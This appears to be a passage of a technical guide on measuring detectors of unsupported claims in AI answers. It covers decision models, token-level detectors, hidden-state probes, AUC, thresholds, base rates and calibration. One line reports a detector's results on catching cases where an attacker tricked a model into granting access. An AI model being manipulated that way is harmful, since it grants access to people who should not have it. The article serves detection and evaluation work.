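Decision models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact in mid-November 2026. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.45%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider and Jev (both 78.7%), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%). Hobbs and Hinson estimate that their own system's score on this test is uncertain by about one point either way, so the order of the top five means little.

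The rankings also don't show that decision models are more accurate than the best general models. Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims, 45 from each dataset. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jev cost less than five cents per thousand claims, and GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. They prompted GPT-6 Astra not to write out any reasoning, and in most cases it did no hidden reasoning either, so the test may understate what it can do.

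The researchers also tried using Jev for most claims and sending only those where its confidence was low to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy. Choosing the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence was not useful for deciding which claims to send.

Hobbs and Hinson found a similar difference in errors while testing GauntletScore, a product their company sells. GauntletScore breaks a claim into parts and asks two decision models questions about each part. Unless both are confident that the source supports the claim, it also asks a general model. It starts from even odds and multiplies them by a capped factor for each reply, counting a contradiction only if two models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of the three models alone on 2,992 claims.

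| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| General model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

The general model caught about 12 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than either decision model, but raised roughly twice as many false alarms. GauntletScore's lead over the general model could be due to chance. Its overall score on the full benchmark, 79.51%, is also statistically tied with nimble-v4-max's.

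GauntletScore keeps every reply and the passage it was based on, so a reviewer can see which part of a claim failed, while a decision model alone gives no explanation. Producing this record takes longer because GauntletScore needed the slower general model for about four claims in five. When the two decision models confidently agreed that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time.

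A developer can raise a decision model's recall by flagging claims at a lower score, but the right threshold varies with the material. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by AI models, including unsupported claims. Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUC of 0.886 across 31 benchmarks, but its average probability often differed from the actual share of bad cases. The researchers recommend setting the threshold on about ten labelled examples.

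### Detectors that mark unsupported words

LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reads the source, the question and the whole answer together, without needing the answer to be split into claims. It gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported, and neighbouring tokens with high probabilities form a marked passage. In the library answer, it would ideally mark only "2020" and "a reading room for children". The highest probability in the answer can serve as the score for the whole answer.

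The model was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported words in AI answers. It comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million parameters. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measured their average times at 53 and 81 milliseconds per answer. Marked words are more useful than a score for correcting an answer, but they don't show which passage of the source is relevant, or whether the source contradicts what they say or doesn't mention it.

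Rathmayr and colleagues say the model's main weakness comes from relying on surface wording, so it can miss a made-up claim worded like the source. Its AUC was 0.897 on texts written from structured data, where an answer should repeat the source's names and numbers, but only 0.746 on summaries.

A newer two-billion-parameter detector from the same group writes out the unsupported passages as text. It reaches an F1 of 0.818 on whole answers, compared with 0.792 for the larger LettuceDetect. But it doesn't give the continuous score that a developer needs to adjust a threshold.

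### Probes on a model's hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes. Hidden states hold information that may never appear in the model's output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them.

Earlier probes for unsupported answers used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Developers therefore needed a new probe for each model and couldn't build one for a model available only through a company's interface. Rathmayr and colleagues instead use a separate model, the observer, which reads the finished answer.

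1. The observer processes the source, the question and the answer once, without writing anything.
2. The program takes the hidden states from a middle layer, keeps only those for tokens in the answer, and averages them. This gives one list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer.
3. It puts the numbers on a common scale and compresses them to 512 values, **x**.
4. A logistic regression turns these values into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported:

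P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + b))

Training sets only the weights **w** and the constant b in the last step and leaves the observer unchanged. The researchers used 15,090 answers from RAGTruth's training set, each labelled unsupported if annotators had marked any part of it. Training took less than an hour per observer on one data-centre GPU.

Averaging over the answer's tokens gave an AUC at least 0.07 higher than reading a single token. Reading the final layer gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.08 lower than reading a middle one. Without compression, one probe fit its training answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9995, but its AUC fell to 0.801 on new answers. Stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) prevented this as well as compression did.

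The test set had 2,700 other RAGTruth answers, 450 from each of six language models. Of these answers, 34.9% had unsupported content. All the results below pool the answers across the six models and three kinds of task, which makes the AUCs higher than they would be within one task.

| Method | Trained on RAGTruth? | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | No | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms, on an older GPU |
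| Prompted judge, Qwen2.5 3B | No | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect-base | Yes | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 3B | Yes | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.884 | 0.752 | 119 ms |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 ms |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 3B, with LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 0.915 | 0.809 | 81 ms |
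| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B, with LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 ms |

Each combination is a weighted average of LettuceDetect (45%) and the probe (55%). The combinations' times assume that both parts run at once without slowing each other down, but in a trial on two GPUs, the work took a third longer. The researchers chose the weights using the test answers, but equal weights would have lowered the best AUC by only 0.0004.

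The gain from combining the methods is the most reliable result, because both were trained on the same data. Adding the largest probe to LettuceDetect-large raised the AUC by 0.060 (95% interval 0.050 to 0.070). The probe helps most on summaries, where LettuceDetect is weakest.

MiniCheck's low score is harder to interpret because MiniCheck had no RAGTruth training, while LettuceDetect and the probes learned from answers that people had labelled under the same rules as the test answers. MiniCheck is also designed to check single sentences, and here it had to judge whole answers. Its score is still strikingly low, given that ranking the answers by length alone gives an AUC of 0.664. Length explains little of the best probe's AUC, which drops only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the comparison is limited to answers of similar length.

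The comparison with prompted judges is also uneven. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer model directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. The probes beat these verdicts by at least 0.166 in AUC, and the researchers conclude that the hidden states carry information missing from the verdicts. But each probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the judges were given none. All four judges used the same untested prompt, and with Llama 3.1 8B it scored an AUC of 0.418, which is worse than chance.

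Another of their experiments suggests that the labels matter a lot. They trained probes on far more examples, but without source documents and with labels based on how many words an answer shared with a correct one. Those probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, although some other settings also differed.

When tested on another dataset, HaluEval, the RAGTruth probes had AUCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, but 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. Changing the model that writes the answers seems to matter less. When the researchers left one of the six models' answers out of the training data, the AUC for those answers usually changed by about 0.02 or less. However, all six models date from 2023, so the test doesn't cover the subtler errors that newer models may make.

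A probe gives one score for the whole answer and can't show which words are unsupported. LettuceDetect can mark those words when the two are used together, but their combined score may flag an answer with no marked words. If LettuceDetect's highest score is 0.30 and the probe's score is 0.90, the weighted average is 0.63. At a threshold of 0.5, the user would see a warning with nothing highlighted.

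## How AUC is calculated

To calculate an AUC, a program compares every unsupported claim with every supported one and counts how often the unsupported claim has the higher score. Suppose a checker scores seven claims that people have already labelled. The three unsupported claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four supported claims score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.

| Unsupported claim | Against 0.7 | Against 0.3 | Against 0.2 | Against 0.1 | Pairs won |
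|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher | higher | higher | 4 |
| 0.6 | lower | higher | higher | higher | 3 |
| 0.4 | lower | higher | higher | higher | 3 |

The unsupported claim has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.833. For m unsupported claims with scores u and n supported claims with scores s, the formula is:

AUC = [ (pairs with u > s) + ½ × (pairs with u = s) ] / (m × n)

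A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means supported claims tend to score higher than unsupported ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, credits the interpretation of AUC as a probability to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil.

Papers also apply the formula to a model's confidence in its own answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), for example, AUC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The two kinds of AUC can differ for the same model. Jev had a median AUC of 0.886 for ranking bad cases above good ones in the tests by Guo and colleagues, but an AUC of only 0.780, pooled over all cases, when its confidence was used to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

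### The ROC curve

AUC is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at different thresholds. The first threshold is above every score, so the checker flags nothing. Each later threshold is low enough to flag one more claim.

| Threshold just below | Newly flagged claim | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | unsupported | 0 | 1/3 |
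| 0.7 | supported | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | unsupported | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | unsupported | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | supported | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | supported | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | supported | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each unsupported claim moves the curve up by a third, and each supported claim moves it right by a quarter. A good checker's curve rises steeply before it moves right, while random scores produce a curve close to the diagonal.

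The area consists of four strips, one for each supported claim. Each strip is 1/4 wide and as tall as the recall at that point, which is the share of unsupported claims that score higher than that supported claim. The strip for the claim at 0.7 has a height of 1/3, and the other three have a height of 1:

area = 1/4 × (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 10/12 = 0.833

Each strip therefore counts the pairs won against one supported claim, which is why the area always equals the pair count.

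### Why TRUE recommended AUC

The calculation uses only the order of the scores. If a developer halves all seven scores, the unsupported claims score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and the supported ones 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The order hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.833. But at a threshold of 0.5, the checker used to catch two of the three unsupported claims and now flags nothing. Squaring the scores, taking their logarithms or making any other change that preserves their order also leaves the AUC unchanged.

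Guo and colleagues found a similar case in practice. In one test, Jev had to detect when an attacker had tricked a model into granting access. Its AUC was 0.953, but half of the successful attacks scored about 0.40 or less, and its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.095. Fitting the threshold to labelled examples raised the F1 to 0.928.

*TRUE* recommended AUC in 2022 because AUC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The paper compared 12 automatic measures that produced different kinds of scores. Some were probabilities from entailment models, some were similarities between texts, and one came from the probability that a language model assigned to the text. No single threshold would have suited them all. Earlier studies had mostly measured how well the average scores of whole AI systems correlated with human ratings, which doesn't show how often a measure is right about an individual text.

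The argument is sound for ranking. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) plotted the scores of three checkers with similar performance on the same kinds of summaries. One gave many scores near both ends of the scale, while the other two were confident only when they gave low scores. A shared cut-off would have favoured whichever checker it happened to suit, whereas AUC measures only how well the scores rank the texts. It also lets researchers compare checkers without using labelled data to tune thresholds.

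A developer who wants to flag claims still needs a threshold, and a good one is harder to find for some checkers than for others. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) took nine of TRUE's datasets and, for each one, turned every measure's scores into verdicts using a rule fitted on the other eight. A question-answering method that ranked third by average AUC, at 0.807 against the leader's 0.815, came first by accuracy, with 75.0% against 74.0%. *TRUE* reports accuracy as well as AUC for the datasets that came with separate examples for tuning.

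### Tied scores

Judging models often give several claims the same score. Suppose the model in the worked example can rate the risk that a claim is unsupported only as "high", "medium" or "low". It rates the unsupported claims high, high and medium, and the supported ones high, medium, low and low. The unsupported claim has the higher rating in eight of the 12 pairs, the same rating in three and the lower rating in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (8 + 1.5) / 12 = 0.792.

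In this case, counting all ties as losses would give an AUC of 0.667, and counting them all as wins would give 0.917. A program that sorts the claims and leaves tied ones in file order could report anything in between. Giving each tie half credit matches the average result of breaking ties at random. According to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the AUC function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, handles ties correctly.

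Ties also give the developer fewer thresholds to choose from. The ROC curve for the three ratings has only two useful points. Flagging the claims rated high catches two-thirds of the unsupported claims at a false positive rate of 1/4, and flagging those rated medium as well catches all of them at a rate of 1/2. The curve joins these points with straight lines, but the checker can operate between them only by flagging some of the tied claims at random.

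A model may not use all the ratings on offer. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a phone and rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. Every model chose "high" for 95% to 100% of its verdicts, and none chose "low". The researchers got a more useful score by counting how many of six judging methods reported success. With GPT-5 mini as the judge and completed tasks as the positives, requiring three methods to report success gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%, and the only setting in between was four.

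Token probabilities are more fine-grained than stated ratings, but they also cluster. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined the probability of "Yes" from models judging answers to school maths problems. Of Gemma 3's 1,319 probabilities, 1,270 were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, and there were only 144 different values in all. Token probabilities still contain useful information. In Guo and colleagues' tests, using only Jev's top answer instead of its probabilities lowered the AUC by an average of 0.06 to 0.09.

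### Sampling error

An AUC from a small test set can be far from the value a larger set would give. Guo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.976 for Jev on 116 conversations based on RAGTruth documents, but only 12 of those conversations contained the unsupported content that Jev had to find. The 12 positives and 104 negatives make 1,248 pairs, and each positive is in a twelfth of them. If one positive had scored below every negative, the AUC could not have been higher than 0.917.

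Hanley and McNeil's standard-error formula gives a rough idea of this uncertainty. With A for the AUC, it reads:

SE = √( [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (m × n) )

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

*Accuracy of Diabetic Retinopathy Staging with a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* uses the formula for medical images and explains the two extra terms. In a checker, Q₁ is the chance that two random unsupported claims both score higher than one random supported claim. Q₂ is the chance that one random unsupported claim scores higher than two random supported ones. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the AUC to 1.96 above it.

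For Jev's result, the standard error is about 0.031, so the interval runs from about 0.91 to the maximum of 1. Ten times as many positives would cut the standard error to 0.010, but ten times as many negatives would leave it at 0.031. The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so a large test set with few unsupported claims can still give an imprecise AUC.

The formula is approximate. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method based on the individual scores, using 40 sets of results from drug research. The two methods agreed closely, but differed most on the sets with the fewest positives (8 and 16).

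Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. A program draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with some items appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the AUC. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Claims from the same answer tend to share errors, so the program should draw whole answers instead of single claims. Guo and colleagues similarly keep all the items built from one source together.

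Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, show how wide these intervals can be. They tested four hallucination detectors that don't use a source document on two small language models, which each answered 200 trivia questions. One model got 12 answers right and the other only 5, so here the correct answers were the small group. The intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. One detector, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, had an AUC of 0.691 on the first model, with an interval from 0.499 (about chance) to 0.859 (good performance).

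The same detector ranked last on the first model and first on the second, but chance alone could have produced the new order. On the second model, all four AUCs lay between 0.856 and 0.892, a range much narrower than any of their intervals. The data are therefore not enough to establish Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the ranking of detectors inverts between models.

When two checkers score the same claims, it is better to calculate the difference between their AUCs in every bootstrap draw. Both are then scored on the same mix of easy and hard claims, which removes much of the noise. *TRUE* used bootstrap tests to compare the best and second-best measures on each of 11 datasets and found a significant difference on only 6.

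### Other measures

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUC or instead of it. The usual estimate of that area is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values recorded each time the threshold is lowered just enough to flag another unsupported claim. In the worked example, this gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.806.

The table shows how the four measures respond to two changes in the worked example. Balanced accuracy and F1 use a threshold of 0.5.

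| Measure | Original scores | All scores halved | Ten copies of each supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.708 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.267 |
| Average precision | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.466 |

Balanced accuracy describes a single point on the ROC curve, so it depends on the threshold but not on how common unsupported claims are. If a checker returns only "flag" or "pass", its curve has one point between the two corners, and its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for choosing judges that will compare AI models. They show that it is equivalent to Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The share of claims that a checker flags is:

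flagged share = false positive rate + J × true share of unsupported claims

If the checker has the same error rates for two AI models, the difference between their flagged shares is J times the true difference. The Leiden checker's J was 0.858 − 0.271 = 0.587, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about six.

F1 depends on the threshold, the base rate and the choice of positive class. In the RAGTruth test where Jev's AUC was 0.976, its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.522. The test had 12 positives (unsupported cases), so only two sets of counts give that figure. Jev either caught all 12 with 22 false alarms or caught six with five false alarms. The first is more likely, because the second fits the AUC only if every other pair was in the right order. If Jev did catch all 12, about two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

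The precision-recall curve needs no fixed threshold, but it changes with the base rate, the share of positives in the data. A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5 on any dataset, but its average precision is roughly equal to the base rate, which is about 0.10 in that RAGTruth test. An average precision of 0.47 would be poor if half the claims were unsupported, but well above chance if 7% were, as in the last column of the table.

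## What AUC leaves out: thresholds and base rates

The usefulness of a checker's flags depends on how common unsupported claims are and where the developer sets the threshold, but neither affects the AUC. Mulakkayala and colleagues report an AUC of 0.881 for the Leiden checker, yet at their threshold of 0.50, three in five of its flags were false alarms.

### Precision at other base rates

Precision follows from the base rate b, the recall R and the false positive rate F:

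precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

For the Leiden checker, R was 0.858 and F was 0.271. The table keeps those two rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Errors caught per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 429 | 136 | 76% |
| 17.4% (the Leiden sample) | 150 | 224 | 40% |
| 8% | 69 | 249 | 22% |
| 2% | 17 | 266 | 6% |

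The AUC would be 0.881 in every row. The 8% row may be closest to ordinary use, because 8% of the RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact are unsupported, and the Leiden answers also come from RAGTruth. The Leiden sample was preselected, and annotators had marked errors in 80.8% of its answers, compared with 34.9% of answers in the full test set.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is unsupported by R / F, which is about 3.2 here. At a base rate of 2%, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 15. For half the flags to be right at that base rate, R / F would have to be 49, so with the same recall, the false positive rate would need to fall from 27.1% to about 1.8%.

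A low base rate of unsupported claims makes the claims that pass look very reliable. If the base rate is 2%, only 0.4% of the passed claims would be unsupported. That figure is weak evidence of the checker's quality, since 98% of the claims were supported before it ran.

### When the two rates change

The table assumes that the checker's recall and false positive rate stay the same as the base rate changes. This is reasonable if the answering model makes the same kinds of errors less often. It fails if a better answering model stops making obvious errors but still makes subtle ones, because recall then falls along with the base rate. It also fails if supported claims become harder to verify, for instance because the sources are longer.

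The Leiden results suggest that the two rates differ between tasks. At the same threshold, the checker flagged 49.6% of claims in answers to questions and 34.3% of claims in summaries. If the two rates were the same for both tasks, 38% of the question-answering claims and 12% of the summary claims would have to be unsupported. A gap that large is possible, but the median P(support) also differed, at 0.562 for question answering and 0.971 for summaries.

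*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a low base rate on checkers of scientific peer reviews. It used a language model to insert errors into human-written reviews, then trained checkers to find claims that the reviewed paper did not support. On artificial test data, where about half the reviews contained errors, its fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had a recall of 85% and a precision of 87%. *HalluPeer* then tested the model on 1,161 real reviews. Two experts, working without the model's output, had found errors in only 20 of them.

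| Checker | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 20 | 252 | 89% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 92% | 85% |

The lower base rate accounts for most of the fine-tuned model's drop in precision from 87% to 7%. Its results on the artificial data imply a false positive rate of about 13%. At that false positive rate and the same recall, precision on the real reviews would have been about 10%. The rest came from a rise in the false positive rate to 22%.

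The two checkers differ by only three points in balanced accuracy, although one produced 84 times as many false alarms as the other. The recall figures are uncertain because there were only 20 errors to find, but the difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance. Lin and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned model as a first screen, since it cut 1,161 reviews to 272 without missing any of the known errors. That makes sense if someone will read all 272 to find the three errors that Claude missed.

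### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A good threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If a missed error costs k times as much, the total cost of a threshold, measured in false alarms, is:

cost = k × missed errors + false alarms

The next table applies this to the Leiden counts, assuming no penalty for a caught error. Each column is a threshold on P(support), and a higher threshold flags more claims.

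| Cost of a missed error (k) | No checker | Flag below 0.10 | Flag below 0.30 | Flag below 0.50 | Flag below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1,206** | 1,352 | 1,572 | 1,720 | 2,325 |
| 5 | 6,030 | 2,368 | **2,348** | 2,404 | 2,757 |
| 10 | 12,060 | 3,638 | 3,318 | **3,259** | 3,297 |
| 20 | 24,120 | 6,178 | 5,258 | 4,969 | **4,377** |

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the best choice is to switch the checker off. The researchers' threshold of 0.50 is the best of these if a missed error is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 20 times as bad, a threshold that flags far more claims would be better.

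A rule for choosing a threshold implicitly weights the two kinds of error, even if it doesn't mention their costs. F1 was highest at 0.10, the lowest of the four thresholds that Mulakkayala and colleagues examined, but that threshold has the highest cost when k is 10. *TRUE* tuned its thresholds to maximise the square root of recall × (1 − false positive rate), which ignores both the costs and the base rate.

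The base rate changes the trade-off as much as the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms does. Raising the Leiden threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 catches 63 more errors and adds 668 false alarms, or about 11 per extra error. At a base rate of 2%, the same change would add about 110 false alarms per extra error. Even flagging only scores below 0.10 would produce about 12 false alarms for each error caught, so the checker would be worth running only if missing an error were at least about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

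### Calibrated scores

With calibrated scores, a developer could set the threshold directly from the costs. If q is the probability that a claim is unsupported, flagging it is worthwhile when q × k is greater than 1 − q, which means:

flag if q > 1 / (1 + k)

For k = 10, the checker should flag every claim with at least a 9.1% chance of being unsupported. But a judging model's score may not match that chance. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that P(support) isn't calibrated, and their counts show how far it differs from the observed frequencies.

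| P(support) | Claims | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 2,050 | 46% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 340 | 18% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 194 | 12% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 275 | 9% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 456 | 9% |
| 0.90 or more | 3,606 | 3% |

If P(support) were calibrated, more than 90% of the claims in the first row would be unsupported, but the annotators marked fewer than half of them as unsupported. A developer who considered the two kinds of error equally bad and treated the score as a probability would flag every claim below 0.50, which would result in 1,720 errors. Not using the checker would result in 1,206.

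For all four values of k, the observed shares give the threshold with the lowest cost in the cost table. For k = 10, the limit of 9.1% falls between the third and fourth rows, which puts the threshold at 0.50.

Platt scaling, a common calibration method, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to labelled examples and uses it to convert each score into a probability. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applied it to the share of an answer's claims that passed a check. Before scaling, this score had a calibration error (the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency) of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the model's stated confidence in its own answer. Platt scaling fitted on half the data cut the score's error to 0.060.

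A judging model that is calibrated at one base rate won't be calibrated at another, even if it behaves exactly as before. If the base rate were 2% instead of 17.4%, only about 8% of the claims in the first row of the Leiden table would be unsupported. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes gave usable probabilities on pooled answers with a base rate of 34.9%, but the probes' F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell to about 0.40 on models with base rates near 10%.

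### Do thresholds transfer to new data?

Developers often have labels for one kind of material and use the checker on another. Opitz simulated this in 2024 by using Platt scaling to set thresholds on eight datasets and applying them to a ninth. Across all 11 measures, most of them much weaker than current judging models, accuracy averaged 64.0%, while AUC averaged 0.739. He concluded that AUC gives an optimistic picture of how well a checker will work.

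The ten-point gap overstates the problem because AUC and accuracy measure different things. Suppose the scores of supported and unsupported texts follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.739 then corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 67% at the best threshold. Most of the gap could therefore remain even with the threshold set correctly.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate. Opitz gives the example of BLEU, an old measure of how many word sequences two texts share. On a set of news summaries called MNBM, BLEU ranked last of the 11 measures by AUC (0.493, slightly worse than chance) but second by accuracy (89.8%). *TRUE* lists 10.2% of these summaries as consistent with their source, so a program that calls every summary inconsistent also scores 89.8%. BLEU's high accuracy therefore reflects only the size of the majority class. The entailment model with the highest AUC on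 this dataset, 0.779, came tenth by accuracy because it sorted the summaries into both groups instead of calling them all inconsistent.

Imbalance also affects the averages. Always choosing the more common label in each dataset would give an average accuracy of 64.8%, slightly above the measures' 64.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to the measures, because a transferred threshold includes no information about which label is more common in the new data. But it shows that average accuracy is weak evidence of whether the measures could tell supported texts from unsupported ones.

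Opitz also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The question-answering method with the highest accuracy and the entailment model with the highest AUC had the same kappa, 0.407. The change of leader from AUC to accuracy is therefore weak evidence that AUC picks the wrong checker.

The evidence for refitting thresholds is better. When Opitz fitted the curve on part of the same dataset, average accuracy rose from 64.0% to 72.3%. Some of that gain could come from learning which label was more common, but average kappa also rose, from 0.240 to 0.308. These figures use the best of three fitting methods in each case.

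Other studies found that thresholds transfer better. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* moved thresholds between two datasets while keeping the same scoring method. The largest loss for methods that score single claims was 0.028. Moving a threshold from one scoring method to another worked much worse, and in some cases failed completely. A developer who replaces the judging model should therefore set a new threshold, even if the material stays the same.

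Calibration can also make scores more comparable across datasets. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that decides when it has enough evidence to answer a question. Its median raw scores differed by up to 0.352 across six datasets. Fitting a logistic curve on one dataset and applying it unchanged to all six reduced the largest difference to 0.048. Similar medians make a shared threshold behave more consistently across datasets, but they don't guarantee the same error rates.

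A threshold refitted on a small sample can fit that sample's quirks. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a checker that sorts citations into four classes. Adjusting the weight of each class raised its average F1 from 84.61 to 86.99 without changing the model. When the researchers chose the weights on half the data and tested them on the other half, the adjusted weights scored higher in four of five trials, by only about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

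The number of labels a developer needs depends on their purpose. The ten examples that Guo and colleagues recommend for Jev may correct a badly misplaced threshold. Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 450 labeled supported claims. Measuring recall takes more labeling when unsupported claims are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a developer would have to label about 5,000 random claims to find 100 unsupported ones.

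### Equal AUCs and few false alarms

Two checkers with the same AUC can perform very differently when a developer can accept only a few false alarms. Suppose checker A gives 60% of unsupported claims a higher score than any supported claim, but its scores don't separate the other 40% from supported claims at all. Checker B gives 60% of supported claims a lower score than any unsupported claim, but its scores don't separate the other 40% from unsupported claims at all. Both have an AUC of 0.80.

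| False positive rate | Recall, checker A | Recall, checker B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

Checker A suits a product that interrupts the user with every flag, since it catches most errors with few false alarms. Checker B is better for a team that must find every error and can review many flags.

*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025), a paper on detecting AI-written text, criticises AUC for giving equal weight to every part of the ROC curve, including false positive rates that nobody would accept. A partial AUC counts only the area up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing that area by the chosen rate gives the average recall over the range. With a limit of 5%, the average recall is 0.61 for checker A and 0.06 for checker B.

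Ayoobi and colleagues average recall over the whole curve instead of setting a sharp limit, and they halve the weight with every five-point increase in the false positive rate. Checker A scores 0.63 on this measure and checker B scores 0.18. With either method, the developer has to decide which false positive rates matter, and should do so before comparing checkers.

The Leiden results don't show how well that checker would perform under a strict limit on false positives. The lowest reported threshold has a false positive rate of 19%. Flagging a random quarter of the claims that score below it would give a false positive rate of about 5% and a recall of about 21%. If the checker ranks those claims better than chance, recall at that false positive rate would be higher, but the AUC of 0.881 isn't enough to calculate how much higher.

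*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways of using a language model to reject wrong mathematical proofs. Each method could reject at most 5% of valid proofs. In the first method, the model judged each proof 16 times, and the score was the number of votes to reject. In the second, it proposed specific errors and voted 16 times on each one, and the score was the highest number of votes for any error. The first method caught none of 58 wrong proofs, while the second caught 45 and rejected two of 50 valid ones.

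The first method failed because some valid solutions had received all 16 votes to reject, so the limit required a score above 16, which was impossible. The task was checking solutions rather than sources, but a source checker would have the same problem if it gave many supported claims its highest rejection score.

### Guaranteed error rates

The simplest way to keep false alarms within a limit is to plot the ROC curve on labelled data and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit, as *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) suggests. The false-alarm rate may still exceed the limit on new data, because the rate measured on the labelled sample is only an estimate. To be 90% confident that the true rate was at most 5%, the proof-checking study set its threshold so that at most one of 100 valid solutions scored above it. Allowing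 five would have met the 5% target on the sample but given much less confidence about new solutions.

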